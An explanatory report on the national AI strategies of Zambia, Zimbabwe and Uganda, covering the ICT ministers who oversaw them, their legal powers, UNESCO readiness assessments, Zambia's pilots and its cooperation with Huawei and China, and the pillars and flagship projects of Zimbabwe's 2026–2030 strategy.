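# The ICT ministers of Zambia, Zimbabwe and Uganda and their national AI strategies

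## Who are the three ministers, and what powers do they have over AI?

The governments of Zambia, Zimbabwe and Uganda have written, or are still writing, national plans for artificial intelligence (AI). In each country, the minister for information and communication technology (ICT) was responsible for this work: Felix Mutati in Zambia, Tatenda Mavetera in Zimbabwe and Chris Baryomunsi in Uganda. Zambia launched a strategy for 2024–2026 in November 2024, and Zimbabwe launched one for 2026–2030 in March 2026. Uganda began with an AI policy and later widened it into a strategy for emerging technologies. A new minister, Justine Kasule Lumumba, took over Uganda's work in June 2026.

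| Minister | Title | First took the post | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix Mutati | Minister of Technology and Science, Zambia | September 2021 | In office, reappointed after the August 2026 election |
| Tatenda Mavetera | Minister of ICT, Postal and Courier Services, Zimbabwe | September 2023 | No change to the post in the October 2026 reshuffle |
| Chris Baryomunsi | Minister of ICT and National Guidance, Uganda | June 2021 | Minister of Health since June 2026 |
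| Justine Kasule Lumumba | Minister of ICT and National Guidance, Uganda | June 2026 | In office |

### Strategy, policy, law and rules

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and priorities for AI and names the bodies responsible. It does not by itself create legal duties, so a ministry that misses a target may face questions in parliament, but nobody can take it to court over the target alone.

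A policy is a statement of the course a government has chosen, normally with the cabinet's approval. It might establish that public bodies should review the risks of an AI system before they buy it. A strategy would then name the office that does the reviews, the year they start and perhaps the budget. In practice governments use the two words loosely, and some "strategies" contain more policy than planning. Who approved the document and whether anyone has money to act on it matter more than its title.

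Parliament passes laws, the president assents to them, and courts enforce them against companies and, often, against the state. A law can also let a minister or regulator make detailed rules, which bind people only as far as that law allows.

Zimbabwe has all of these layers. Its Cyber and Data Protection Act of 2021 made the telecoms regulator, the Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of Zimbabwe (POTRAZ), the data protection authority too. Regulations issued under the act in 2024 require organisations that handle personal data to get a licence from POTRAZ and appoint a data protection officer. A bank that trains a model on its customers' records without the required licence breaks these regulations. The AI strategy followed in 2026 and is not legally binding.

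Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 and Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 cover similar matters. All three acts also restrict decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing, such as a loan refusal that no human has reviewed. These clauses are older than the strategies and contain little about how to build or test an AI system, but unlike a strategy, they are legally binding.

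### How the ministers came to office

Mutati is an accountant who has served in several cabinets. UN Global Compact's *Felix Mutati* lists earlier posts in finance, commerce, works and supply, and energy and water. He also led a small party, the Movement for Democratic Change, and allied with Hakainde Hichilema for the 2021 election, which Hichilema won.

The biography dates his appointment to 17 September 2021, but 7 September is more likely. Mining Weekly's *Zambia names new mines minister, c.bank governor resigns* reports that Hichilema chose him in the first wave of cabinet appointments on a Tuesday, which was 7 September, and Open Zambia's *HH Names Full Cabinet, Appoints New BOZ Governor* lists him in the president's first full cabinet of 24 ministers. The 17 September date may be a mistake, or it may record a later formality.

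Mutati had no constituency at the time. Lusaka Times listed him among four people whom Hichilema nominated to Parliament and then made ministers, so Mutati owed his seat and his portfolio to the president. According to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia's new President has high hopes for newly formed tech ministry*, Hichilema set up the new ministry to promote innovation and economic growth, and at the swearing-in he called technology a major catalyst for development.

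His tenure has a gap in it. Mutati left office when Parliament dissolved ahead of the August 2026 election, and ITWeb Africa's *Zambia praises Mutati's digital transformation drive* describes two farewell events, one held by his ministry and one by the mobile operators' association. The tributes were warm. Zambia's fibre network had grown from 15,000 km to more than 42,000 km during his term, and over 893 telecoms sites had moved to 5G. (The people paying tribute were his own staff and the companies his ministry oversees, so the praise needs some discounting.)

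Despite the farewell, Hichilema reappointed him after winning a second term. *Strengthening Public-Private Partnerships in Information and Communications Technology (ICT) Development*, a release from Zambia's Ministry of Technology and Science dated 11 November 2026, mentions his reappointment under the same title but doesn't give its date. The reappointment must have come between the start of Hichilema's second term, around the beginning of September, and that release. Hichilema was filling his cabinet in stages during these weeks. *President Hichilema Charges New Ministers to Drive Grow Zambia Agenda*, from Zambia's State House, records the ministers of transport and housing taking their oaths as late as 29 October.

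Mavetera, a former actress, sat in parliament for the ruling party, ZANU-PF, in a seat reserved for women before winning the constituency of Chikomba West in August 2023. President Emmerson Mnangagwa gave her the ICT ministry the following month, when her predecessor, Jenfan Muswere, moved to the information ministry. She held the post when Mnangagwa launched the AI strategy on 13 March 2026, an event that United Nations in Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation* describes. Mnangagwa changed his economic team in October 2026, but the two appointments in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) concern finance and economic development and did not affect her portfolio.

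Baryomunsi is a physician who represented Kinkizi East in western Uganda. He had been a minister of state, a junior minister under a cabinet minister, first for health and then for housing. President Yoweri Museveni promoted him to the cabinet as ICT minister in June 2021. Five years later Museveni moved him back to health, this time as head of the ministry. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), a report of 9 June 2026, lists Baryomunsi as sworn in for health and Lumumba for ICT and national guidance at the same ceremony at State House, Entebbe.

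Lumumba's background is in party management more than technology. She served as the government's chief whip, then as secretary general of the ruling National Resistance Movement, and from 2021 as minister for general duties in the prime minister's office. She has no constituency in the new parliament. After the Appointments Committee approved her, she took her seat on 10 June 2026 as an ex officio member, one who sits by virtue of her office. She can present government business, answer questions and join debates, but she cannot vote (The Independent, Kampala, *Uganda*, 2026). Because the ruling party has a large majority, her lack of a vote is unlikely to determine whether an AI bill passes. Her standing with the president and the cabinet probably matters much more.

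### What each ministry controls

The three ministers have older powers, mostly over telecoms and data, and a claim to coordinate everyone else. None of them controls AI in the way a transport minister controls driving licences.

Mutati's portfolio is the broadest, since his ministry combines ICT with science. It oversees the telecoms regulator, the Zambia Information and Communications Technology Authority, and houses the office that enforces the Data Protection Act. The ministry also covers research, and at his farewell Mutati thanked his staff for their work on the country's "national nuclear and science initiatives". The government's own computer systems are outside the ministry, under the Smart Zambia Institute, which runs electronic government and belongs to the Office of the President. A plan to put AI into tax offices or the civil registry therefore needs the institute's cooperation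 as well as Mutati's approval.

Zimbabwe's ICT ministry covers telecoms, post and courier services. It also supervises POTRAZ, the regulator that licenses mobile networks and polices the use of personal information, which gives Mavetera more direct influence over data than her title suggests. The ministry of higher and tertiary education is responsible for science, universities and the national High Performance Computing Centre, which Mnangagwa wants to use fully for AI research. The ICT minister can ask that ministry for time on the centre's machine.

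Of the three countries, Uganda divides responsibility for ICT most visibly. Lumumba's ministry oversees the Uganda Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, and the National Information Technology Authority, which handles government IT and contains the data protection office. The ministry is also responsible for "national guidance", which covers government communication and civic messaging. This has little to do with AI but takes up a minister's time. Lumumba has two ministers of state, Joyce Ssebugwawo for information and Alioni Yorke Odria for national guidance. Both titles include ICT, but neither junior minister is specifically responsible for technology, so Lumumba may well handle AI herself.

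Jonard Asiimwe, who took the oath alongside her, is the separate minister for science, technology and innovation in the Office of the President. That office funds research and supports local manufacturers such as the electric-bus maker Kiira Motors. Either minister could plausibly be responsible for an AI laboratory or a chip-assembly project. A strategy for "emerging technologies", a wider term than AI, increases the overlap.

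### What they cannot do alone

All three ministers serve at their president's pleasure. Zambia's president appoints ministers under Articles 92 and 116 of the constitution, which State House cited in March 2026 (Lusaka Times, *Hichilema replaces Muchima, Mubanga in ministerial changes*, 2026). Zimbabwe's president appoints them under Section 104(1), which also lets him decide which laws each minister administers. Uganda's president appoints ministers with parliament's approval.

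In late October 2026 Hichilema wrote to Zambia's Parliament for permission to create, merge and dissolve ministries, as Article 92(2)(d) requires. *HH to realign ministries* (Kunda, 2026) reported that the vice-president would move the motion. On 11 November the Ministry of Technology and Science still had the same name and minister. If Hichilema had merged it into another ministry, responsibility for the AI strategy would have moved with it, in the last weeks of the period the strategy covers.

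Money comes from the finance ministry and from parliament's vote on the budget, so a research centre announced in a strategy will not be built unless it has a budget line. Under Zimbabwe's October reshuffle, Mthuli Ncube keeps finance, while the businessman Kudakwashe Tagwirei takes a separate portfolio for economic development and investment promotion. Mavetera may now need Ncube for public funds and Tagwirei for help in attracting private investors.

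Passing a new law takes longer. An ICT minister who wants an AI act must first persuade the cabinet. Government lawyers, who answer to the justice ministry or the attorney general, then draft the bill. In Uganda the finance ministry must also certify what the bill will cost before parliament considers it. The bill then goes through committee hearings and a vote, and needs the president's assent. Regulations under an existing act are much quicker because a minister can often issue them without a parliamentary debate, so the data protection acts are more useful to these ministers than they may look. But regulations cannot go far beyond the parent act. A minister could probably use them to tighten the rules on how AI systems handle personal data, but could not use them to create a new AI regulator.

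Other ministries would use the technology. A tool that predicts disease outbreaks needs the health ministry's records and staff, and advice to farmers needs the agriculture ministry's field officers. The ICT minister can convene the other ministers and set technical standards, but has no authority to give them orders. A president can give such orders, which is one reason it matters that Mnangagwa launched Zimbabwe's strategy himself. The launch took place at the New Parliament House, but the strategy is not an act of parliament.

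If a minister leaves, the permanent secretary, the senior civil servant who runs the ministry, can keep the drafting going. But the new minister has to rebuild political support, such as cabinet colleagues' agreement to share data or the finance minister's tentative promise of funding.

### The African Union's strategy and UNESCO's assessment

Two outside frameworks shape what these governments write. The first is the Continental AI Strategy of the African Union (AU), to which all three countries belong. African ICT ministers endorsed a draft in June 2024, and the AU's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, adopted it that July. It covers 2025 to 2030, and its five focus areas are gaining the benefits of AI, building the skills and infrastructure for it, reducing its risks, attracting investment, and cooperating across borders. It calls for member states to write national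 strategies during its first phase, but there is no penalty for states that don't, because the strategy is guidance and not a treaty like the AU's Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection, which binds the states that ratify it.

The second framework, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), is more practical. It reviews how prepared a country is to use AI ethically. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, devised it to help governments apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. A newer version is called RAM 2.0.

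An assessment starts when a government agrees to one and names a ministry to lead it, often the ICT ministry. UNESCO and the government then assemble a national team that usually includes officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. An expert does most of the research, using published data, laws and interviews to complete a long questionnaire of statistical and open questions.

The questions fall under five headings:

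- **Legal and regulatory:** whether the country has data protection law, rules for public purchasing, and any policy on AI.
- **Social and cultural:** who is online and who is not, how women and speakers of minority languages fare, and whether the public trusts the technology.
- **Scientific and educational:** how much AI research the country produces, and what its schools and universities teach.
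- **Economic:** the labour market, the size of the technology sector, and investment in it.
- **Technical and infrastructural:** electricity, internet access, computing power, and the quality of official statistics.

The team next tests its findings in consultations and usually holds a validation workshop, where participants can correct errors and dispute conclusions. The resulting country report describes the gaps and recommends ways to address them, such as passing a missing law or training officials to buy AI systems. The report does not certify that individual systems are safe. UNESCO has a separate tool for examining those, the Ethical Impact Assessment.

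The government under review helps to run and validate the review, so the lead ministry could use its comments to weaken or remove findings that embarrass it. But officials who helped to write the report may also find it harder to ignore. Zimbabwe's report dates from 2025, the year before its strategy, and at the launch the UN's resident coordinator, Edward Kallon, called it one of the strategy's "foundational bricks". It makes sense to find out what is missing before planning, but a readiness report's recommendations bind a government no more than a strategy does. A minister who wants to act on a recommendation still has to go to the cabinet, the finance ministry and, for a new law, parliament.

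## What does Zambia's AI strategy say, and what has followed from it?

Zambia wrote its 2024–2026 AI strategy before it underwent UNESCO's AI readiness review, RAM 2.0. Mutati's ministry did not hold an expert consultation on the review until June 2026, about six months before the strategy was due to end.

### How the government wrote the strategy

In mid-2024 Mutati told a trade event in Kitwe, on the Copperbelt, that the AI strategy would be out within two months. The ministry had finished its draft, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia confirms completion of AI strategy*, but Larry Mweetwa, the acting director for science and technology, said talks with stakeholders would begin soon. The ministry seems to have had a full draft before it consulted widely.

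The draft was apparently not final. *Zambia Embarks on AI Initiative, Collaborates with Global Partners for Strategic Framework* (Ranjan, 2024) reported that Mutati told a conference in Lusaka in early July that Zambia was still working on the strategy with the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments and was founded by the former British prime minister. A few days later, in Livingstone, he named Finland's government as another partner and gave a launch date of 24 October, the 60th anniversary of independence. He said the launch would "signify the rebirth of Zambia at 60 years" (Mulenga, 2024).

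The ministry launched the strategy four weeks after the anniversary it had aimed for. Ranjan (2024), in *Zambia Unveils AI Strategy to Accelerate Digital Transformation and Economic Growth*, reported the launch on 21 November. The delay was small, though the plan covers barely two years.

Mutati credited Zambian experts with developing the strategy and described Finland and the institute as supporters, according to Zambia Monitor's *Zambia launches artificial intelligence strategy to boost digital economy*. Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* lists a third outside contributor, USAID Open Spaces, a programme of the American aid agency that Washington closed in 2025. The center's analysts worry about whose priorities guide African strategies when foreign organisations help to write them. That question is fair to ask of Zambia's strategy, but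 hard to answer without knowing who drafted which parts.

### Vision, pillars and timetable

The strategy aims to make Zambia a "regional hub for 'AI for development' innovation", as quoted in *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens* (Nyakundi and Chetty, 2025), an analysis for the think tank Research ICT Africa. The government hopes that firms building AI for poorer countries will set up in Zambia and test their products there.

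It starts from a fairly frank diagnosis. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists limited digital infrastructure, too few skilled people, scattered data and no dedicated framework for governing AI. The remedies fall under six pillars, which CIPIT's *Zambia’s National AI Strategy* sets out. (CIPIT is a centre for technology and intellectual property law at Strathmore University in Nairobi.)

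| Pillar | Main plans |
|---|---|
| Policy and regulation | National AI policies, a National AI Council, and checks on compliance with the telecoms regulator's help |
| Human capital | AI courses from primary school to university, professional training, public literacy campaigns |
| Infrastructure and data | Broadband, cloud services, high-performance computing centres, national data repositories |
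| Research and innovation | An Emerging Technologies Centre of Excellence, and joint work by universities, companies and government |
| Industry and sectors | Pilot projects, with the successful ones extended nationwide |
| International collaboration | Research partnerships abroad and a part in regional and global AI policy |

Accounts of the strategy's priority sectors differ slightly. All include health, agriculture, education and mining. Nyakundi and Chetty add climate and public services, while the OECD adds finance and public services. CIPIT mentions applications such as automation in mines, precision agriculture and AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

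Neither summary gives a budget or a numerical target, such as how many teachers the government will train or how much computing power it will buy. The OECD summary describes a monitoring framework with performance indicators, regular public reports, and evaluations at the middle and end of the strategy's period. The midpoint fell around November 2025, but the OECD entry, which Zambia's national contact point added in April 2026, contains no results from a mid-term evaluation.

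The timetable has three phases. In the first 100 days, the government was to set up the governing bodies, begin pilots and find global partners. Counting from the launch, this phase ended on 1 March 2025. The remaining months of the first year were for regulation, literacy programmes and bringing AI into education. In the second year, which ended in November 2026, AI was to spread across the main sectors while the state improved infrastructure and enforced compliance.

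(The OECD entry gives the period as 2024–2026 in its title and 2025–2027 in its overview. Zambian officials and UNESCO both treat 2026 as the last year.)

The Global Center on AI Governance considers this schedule unrealistic, which seems right. Much of the plan depends on reliable electricity and rural internet access, which take many years to build. A literacy campaign could start within a year, but a national computing centre would probably take longer.

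### The council and the other bodies

The National AI Council, a group of experts, is to advise the government on AI, consult outside interests and oversee monitoring of the strategy. Technical Working Groups, one for each main sector, are to solve practical problems and supervise the work. A health group, for example, might decide what records a diagnostic tool needs and how hospitals should test it.

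The role of the Emerging Technologies Centre of Excellence is less settled. CIPIT describes a hub for research on Zambian problems, while the Global Center on AI Governance describes an office for international cooperation that would raise money and keep Zambia in line with global standards. One centre could do both, but the two roles require different staff.

The strategy gives most of the remaining work to existing institutions. Mutati's ministry coordinates the effort, the Smart Zambia Institute handles AI in government services, and the Data Commissioner's office polices the use of personal data. The boldest assignment extends the telecoms regulator's mandate to AI regulation and ethics, but the regulator would still need legal powers before it could penalise a company for an unsafe AI system.

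It is unclear whether the council exists. It was due within the first 100 days, but the OECD entry, written more than a year after that deadline, describes its role without naming a member or a date of appointment. In June 2026 Abdul Lamin, UNESCO's regional head for human and social sciences, was still listing governance structures among the requirements for successful implementation. A working council would probably have left more evidence, though the lack of it doesn't prove that nobody has appointed one. It is also unclear whether the working groups and the centre of excellence exist. As of June 2026, OECD's *AI initiatives from Zambia* listed only the strategy itself.

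### Mutati on jobs, copper and growth

Mutati has made two different promises about jobs. In Kitwe in mid-2024 he said that AI would create "alternative jobs", which implies that some people will need new ones. In Livingstone that July he said that AI would raise productivity and would not take Zambians' jobs: "It has come to enhance your work." By the launch on 21 November he was promising wealth and new jobs, and RCV News' *GOV’T LAUNCHES ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE STRATEGY* quotes him calling AI "a beacon of hope for humanity".

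The reports of these speeches include no employment forecast or study of any Zambian industry. The productivity claim is the more plausible one, but it doesn't settle what will happen to jobs. If a mine produces the same amount of ore with fewer workers, productivity rises and employment falls, unless the mine expands. At the launch Mutati also promised the "elimination of redundancy" in public services. He presumably meant duplicated procedures, but eliminating those could also eliminate the jobs of people who carry them out.

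Nyakundi and Chetty want the strategy to cover labour market disruption more fully, along with who benefits from AI in farming and mining. In June 2026 the ministry's permanent secretary, Brilliant Habeenzu, cited African Development Bank research projecting that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035. That is an estimate of growth across the continent, so it is little help in judging how AI would affect jobs in Zambia or who would benefit.

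Mutati's claim about copper is easier to test. He said in Kitwe that AI would speed up mineral exploration and so help Zambia produce 3 million tonnes of copper a year, more than three and a half times the roughly 820,000 tonnes it mined in 2024. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia, SA strengthen innovation ties* reports that he gave 2030 as the deadline in later talks with South Africa.

AI software that combines geological maps, drilling records and satellite images may show a company where to drill next, which saves money on dry holes. But after a discovery, the company still has to measure the deposit, raise finance, obtain permits and build the mine, which commonly takes more than ten years. Very little of the copper that AI helps to find after 2024 will therefore reach the market by 2030. Better maintenance and ore sorting at existing mines could raise output sooner, but Mutati's argument in Kitwe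 was about exploration. In the South African talks he linked the target to recent improvements in energy supply, which seem more likely to raise output this decade.

His most recent formula is the "five I's": digital identity, interoperability, intelligence, inclusivity and infrastructure. He presented them to a Czech delegation as the means to double Zambia's economy by 2031, according to *Zambia, Czech Republic Explore Partnership in Trade, Innovation and Digital Transformation*, a Ministry of Technology and Science release of 16 November 2026. Doubling an economy in five years takes growth of about 15% a year. Inflation would account for some of that growth if the target is in current prices. The release does not specify whether it is, and does not estimate AI's contribution.

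The list also differs from the one he gave at the launch, when his five "building blocks" were connectivity, reliable data, trust, entrepreneurship and partnerships. Identity and interoperability (the ability of separate computer systems to exchange data) are new. They are mostly jobs for the state, and a sensible place to start, because an AI tool for social benefits won't work well if the ministries involved can't tell that two records belong to the same person.

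### Criticism and the government's answers

CIPIT likes the strategy and thinks other African countries could copy its structure. It notes briefly that poor infrastructure, a shortage of skilled professionals and limited research funding remain serious hurdles. The government's own diagnosis includes the first two. The Zambian foreword to a 2026 innovation profile by ITU (2026), the UN's telecoms agency, also acknowledges gaps in rural connectivity and the affordability of digital services.

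A country can import a trained model and rent computing power abroad, but it needs to pay researchers to develop "homegrown" AI. Neither summary of the strategy includes a figure for their salaries.

The World Bank tested teachers and students in Zambia's vocational colleges and found that few knew much about online safety, including how to recognise phishing or create a secure password. People at this level need basic digital training before a course on AI will be of much use.

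Analysts at the Global Center on AI Governance go further than CIPIT, asking how governments will enforce rules on AI in hospitals and schools when they have struggled to enforce their data protection acts. They also note that Zambia ranked 92nd of 138 jurisdictions in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, with particularly low scores for governance. Nyakundi and Chetty argue that the consultation did not meaningfully include marginalised groups.

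Habeenzu has addressed the enforcement problem, though not in reply to these critics. ITWeb Africa's *AI contribution to Zambia's GDP expected to rise* reports that, at a workshop soon after the launch, he said the government planned to tighten the Data Protection Act. A stricter act would help only if the Data Commissioner also had the staff to apply it.

### Pilots, Huawei and the talks with China

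Most of the visible activity in 2026 has been agreements, training and pilots. Mutati's ministry signed a memorandum with the British company Obrizum to try out AI in secondary schools and vocational colleges (ITWeb Africa, *Zambia to pilot AI integration in education system*). In October the ministry was piloting Njila.ai, a career-guidance platform for young people that is meant to connect vocational training with jobs (Whitehead 2026, *Zambia Pilots AI Career Guidance Platform to Link Vocational Training With Jobs*). The World Bank says its findings on vocational colleges helped shape an AI career-guidance pilot in Zambia, probably this one. Njila.ai could eventually provide some of the evidence that Mutati's speeches lacked, if the ministry tracks how many users find work and compares them with similar young people who didn't use it.

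The larger projects involve China. Li (2026), in *Chinese Digital Engagement in Zambia*, calls China the dominant external actor in Zambia's digital and telecoms sector, where Chinese companies have spent nearly two decades building much of the main infrastructure, at first with loans from Chinese state banks. In May 2026 the Smart Zambia Institute signed a memorandum with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, on AI and cloud infrastructure for government. Vice-President Mutale Nalumango said the two will co-invest in a national data centre so that critical data can stay in Zambia, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*.

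This is an attempt at data sovereignty, a state's control over where data about its people is stored and under whose law. A local data centre keeps the data in the country, but it gives the state less control if only the supplier's engineers can repair or upgrade the system. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov’t* quotes Kasali Musenge, the government's chief technology officer, calling dependence on outside expertise "a form of digital sovereignty risk". He required every AI system in government to fit the national digital architecture, protect data sovereignty and be secure by design.

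Wider talks followed in August, while Mutati was out of office. At a seminar on AI cooperation, Chinese speakers focused on adapting AI to Zambian conditions, and the ambassador, Han Jing, offered further help with skills and infrastructure (Zambia Monitor's *China reaffirms support for Zambia’s digital transformation*). Whitehead (2026) reported on 17 August that senior Zambian officials had set sovereignty conditions for the cooperation (*Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*). These conditions will matter most when they are written into the contracts, for example as clauses on who holds the encryption keys and who trains the Zambian engineers.

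Zambia and China have continued to cooperate since. On 26 October Mulungushi University gained Africa's first Confucius Institute devoted to AI, according to Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026). A week later Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute began training officials in subjects including the national strategy, language models and AI agents (Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026)). This training might reduce the dependence that worries Musenge, or produce officials who know only Huawei's products.

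Zambia has also sided with Chinese initiatives abroad. The two countries co-chair a group at the UN on building AI capacity, and Habeenzu told CRI Online's *中国倡议、多国参与！赞比亚科技部常务秘书谈AI全球共建共享* (2026) in November that Zambia was a founding signatory of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. (Xinhua and CRI are Chinese state media and had no reason to dwell on the risks.)

### RAM 2.0 and the next strategy

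Habeenzu opened the two-day RAM 2.0 consultation in Lusaka in June 2026. UNESCO had picked Zambia as one of the pilot countries for the revised method, and the ministry wanted the results to shape its next AI policy because the current strategy was about to expire. Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026) reports Lamin's warning that having a strategy does not mean institutions are ready, and this warning fits Zambia's record since 2024 rather well.

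Lamin expected the assessment to produce recommendations for both a new strategy and a "governance framework". The framework could be an AI bill, amendments to the Data Protection Act or just another policy document. In June none of this had been produced, and the government had about six months left to complete the assessment, draft the new strategy and get it through cabinet. The first strategy took at least five months to go from a supposedly finished draft to a launch.

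If the old strategy expires before a new one is ready, the Huawei agreement and the pilots can continue. The National AI Council is at greater risk, because the strategy is its only known basis.

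## What does Zimbabwe's AI strategy commit the government to?

Zimbabwe's strategy for 2026–2030 commits the government to teaching AI from primary school upwards, building computing centres, spreading AI through twelve sectors and setting up new bodies to oversee it. The document contains no implementation budget. Unlike Zambia, Zimbabwe finished its UNESCO readiness report before its strategy.

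### From the readiness report to the launch

UNESCO sponsored Zimbabwe as one of six African pilot countries for its AI ethics recommendation and readiness method. ZBC News' *Eighteenth post-cabinet media briefing*, the text of a government statement from June 2025, records that the cabinet "considered and noted" the resulting report. By October the government was calling this decision an approval, although a cabinet can note a report without accepting its recommendations.

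The report found persistent gaps in legal harmonisation, coordination between institutions, infrastructure and skills, according to MISA Zimbabwe's *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe’s Digital Sector* (2026). (MISA Zimbabwe is the national branch of the Media Institute of Southern Africa, which campaigns for media freedom.) *Zimbabwe Targets AI-Driven Growth Under New National Strategy* (Kassouwi, 2026) notes that a 2024 UN ranking of online government put Zimbabwe 149th out of 193 countries.

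Mavetera's ministry then worked on a draft in Kadoma and held public consultations in Harare on 28 August, Bulawayo on 9 September and Masvingo on 11 September. Magaya, who gives these dates in *Strategy without statute*, calls the process relatively open by Zimbabwean standards but adds that the public record doesn't show how far it reached beyond urban groups.

The ministry had planned to launch the strategy on 1 October 2025, less than three weeks after the Masvingo meeting, but the cabinet did not approve it until 14 October, as Veritas' *Post-Cabinet Press Briefing* (2025) records. The ministry still had only 33 days after the last consultation to consider what people had told it before the cabinet's decision. Mnangagwa launched the strategy five months later, on 13 March 2026.

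### Six pillars

The strategy has six pillars, though some press reports say four. The cabinet listed the six when it approved the strategy, in a statement printed in the state-owned Herald's *Zim recognised by Forbes as the world’s best must-visit destination for 2025*. The same six appear in OECD's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026), a database entry submitted by Zimbabwe's contact point. Magaya also found them in the 73-page published text.

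| Pillar | Main plans |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI teaching from primary school, Presidential AI Scholarships, a "Come Home to Build" programme for Zimbabweans abroad |
| Infrastructure and "computational sovereignty" | High-performance computing, data centres, a national data platform |
| Adoption | AI in twelve sectors, including farming, mining, health and defence |
| Governance, ethics and regulation | Oversight bodies, rules that vary with a system's risk, a regulatory sandbox |
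| Research and innovation | An investment fund, joint laboratories, a national competition |
| International collaboration | A part in UN, African Union and southern African work on AI |

NewsDay names only four pillars, which are talent, infrastructure, adoption and ethical governance. United Nations in Zimbabwe's account of the launch also lists four, and neither includes research or international collaboration as a pillar. The lower number may have come from Mnangagwa's launch speech, which seems to have followed four themes.

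"Computational sovereignty" extends data sovereignty from records to machines. A country has it if its researchers and ministries can run AI on computers within its borders and under its law. It is part of a wider vision that the cabinet summarised under three headings: economic sovereignty, cultural and social determination, and inclusive development. *Zimbabwe's Algorithm of Empowerment*, by Murwira, quotes the foreword, in which Mnangagwa calls AI "a tool of empowerment" and a guardian of the country's values. Those values centre on Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that locates a person's humanity in relationships with other people.

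### Timetable, targets and money

The strategy has three phases. Foundation Building covers 2025 and 2026, Scaling Core Applications covers 2027 and 2028, and Ecosystem Maturation and Leadership covers the last two years. Mnangagwa launched the plan with less than ten months left to meet the first phase's milestones.

One of those milestones is AI literacy at primary-school level by the end of 2026. Magaya doubts that Zimbabwe can meet it, because the country has been short of teachers for over a decade and the ones it has would first need to learn the subject. A second target is for 60% of adults to be AI-literate by 2030. The difficulty depends on how a ministry measures AI literacy. It could reach 60% fairly easily by counting everyone who had heard a radio programme about chatbots, but would have almost no chance if people had to use an AI tool and spot its mistakes.

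The adoption pillar is just as ambitious. Zimbabwe plans to bring AI into twelve sectors at once, and Magaya notes that better-resourced African states have taken more than five years to digitise a single one. The document doesn't set out which sectors should come first, but Mnangagwa gave some indication at the launch, where he announced flagship projects in precision agriculture, disease outbreak prediction, mining, public services and corruption detection.

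The strategy's largest gap is funding. Magaya found no implementation budget, and no figure for the capital that the data centres or the investment fund would need. The strategy calls for data centres built to Tier IV, the highest standard in common use, which requires a site to keep running when any one piece of equipment fails. Such a centre typically costs tens of millions of US dollars before staff and power. The Habari Network adds that the national data platform depends on rural internet connections that the strategy does not fund. The finance ministry could still pay for all this through the annual budget.

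### The five flagship projects

The cabinet hoped to speed up the strategy with five flagship projects, and *Zim AI strategy* (Tendai, 2026) lists the same five. Two of them are the AI Grand Challenge, a national competition to solve practical problems, with a first round on food security, and Nzwisiso, a public campaign on the benefits and risks of AI, named after the Shona word for understanding.

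The National AI and Data Platform, or Project Pangolin, would give Zimbabwean researchers and developers computing power and national datasets in one place. For example, a university team building a tool to recognise maize disease could get crop records and computer time there instead of renting a foreign company's servers. ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe unveils five-year strategy for AI innovation* reports that the government will introduce the platform gradually.

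The Mugove Fund would invest public money alongside private investors in "certified" AI start-ups, according to iAfrica. Whoever certifies them will have much power over the young industry, because start-ups without a certificate can't get state capital.

The regulatory sandbox, the Innovation Crucible, would let start-ups test AI products for a limited time without meeting every rule. For example, a lender might try a credit-scoring model on a few hundred customers while POTRAZ watched for unfair refusals. POTRAZ can presumably relax only the rules it administers, so a lender would still need the central bank's agreement to relax banking rules, and a hospital would need the health ministry's agreement to relax medical rules.

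### Who is to do what

The AI Strategy Implementation Office, inside Mavetera's ministry, would handle day-to-day work. It would coordinate other ministries, run technical working groups, and collect progress figures and publish them on public dashboards. According to the OECD entry, a National AI Council above the office would give strategic direction and oversee annual reviews.

Sources disagree about where the regulator, the National Digital Regulatory Committee, sits. The cabinet's statement and Magaya's reading place it under or within POTRAZ. MISA Zimbabwe says the president chairs the committee and the ICT ministry is its secretariat, with only a steering committee in POTRAZ. A committee of POTRAZ officials could advise on licences and complaints, but one chaired by the president could hardly answer to a telecoms regulator. The government may have changed the design between October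 and March, or the document may use similar names for separate layers. In June 2026 the ministry was still finalising the committee's terms of reference, so officials may not have settled the matter.

Under either arrangement, POTRAZ would take on the sandbox in addition to regulating telecoms and data protection. Magaya warns of a "super-regulator", a worry that civil society groups raised while parliament was considering the data protection law in 2021. Magaya suggests separate units with their own budgets. A single regulator saves money and keeps scarce experts in one place, but POTRAZ would sometimes have to judge, as data protection authority, a product it had supported in its own sandbox.

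### What Mavetera promised and what followed

Mavetera's first theme was data sovereignty. When the cabinet approved the strategy, she said it would support growth and innovation and "ensure data sovereignty while managing risks responsibly" (Mushonga, *Zimbabwe cabinet greenlights AI strategy*, 16 October 2025). In *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy*, an analysis for the digital-rights group CIPESA, Wanyama confirms that the strategy favours local data infrastructure over storage abroad.

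Madzianike reports in *Zim unveils home‑grown National AI Strategy* that she called the strategy a home-grown blueprint at its launch on 13 March 2026. This is partly true, since Zimbabweans held the consultations and Magaya considers the Ubuntu ethics "genuinely African". But Magaya traces the six-pillar structure to Egypt's 2021 strategy and the African Union's, the language of risk to the European Union's AI Act, and the sandbox to a British financial regulator. Borrowing from tested models is sensible, and the government would lose nothing by acknowledging it.

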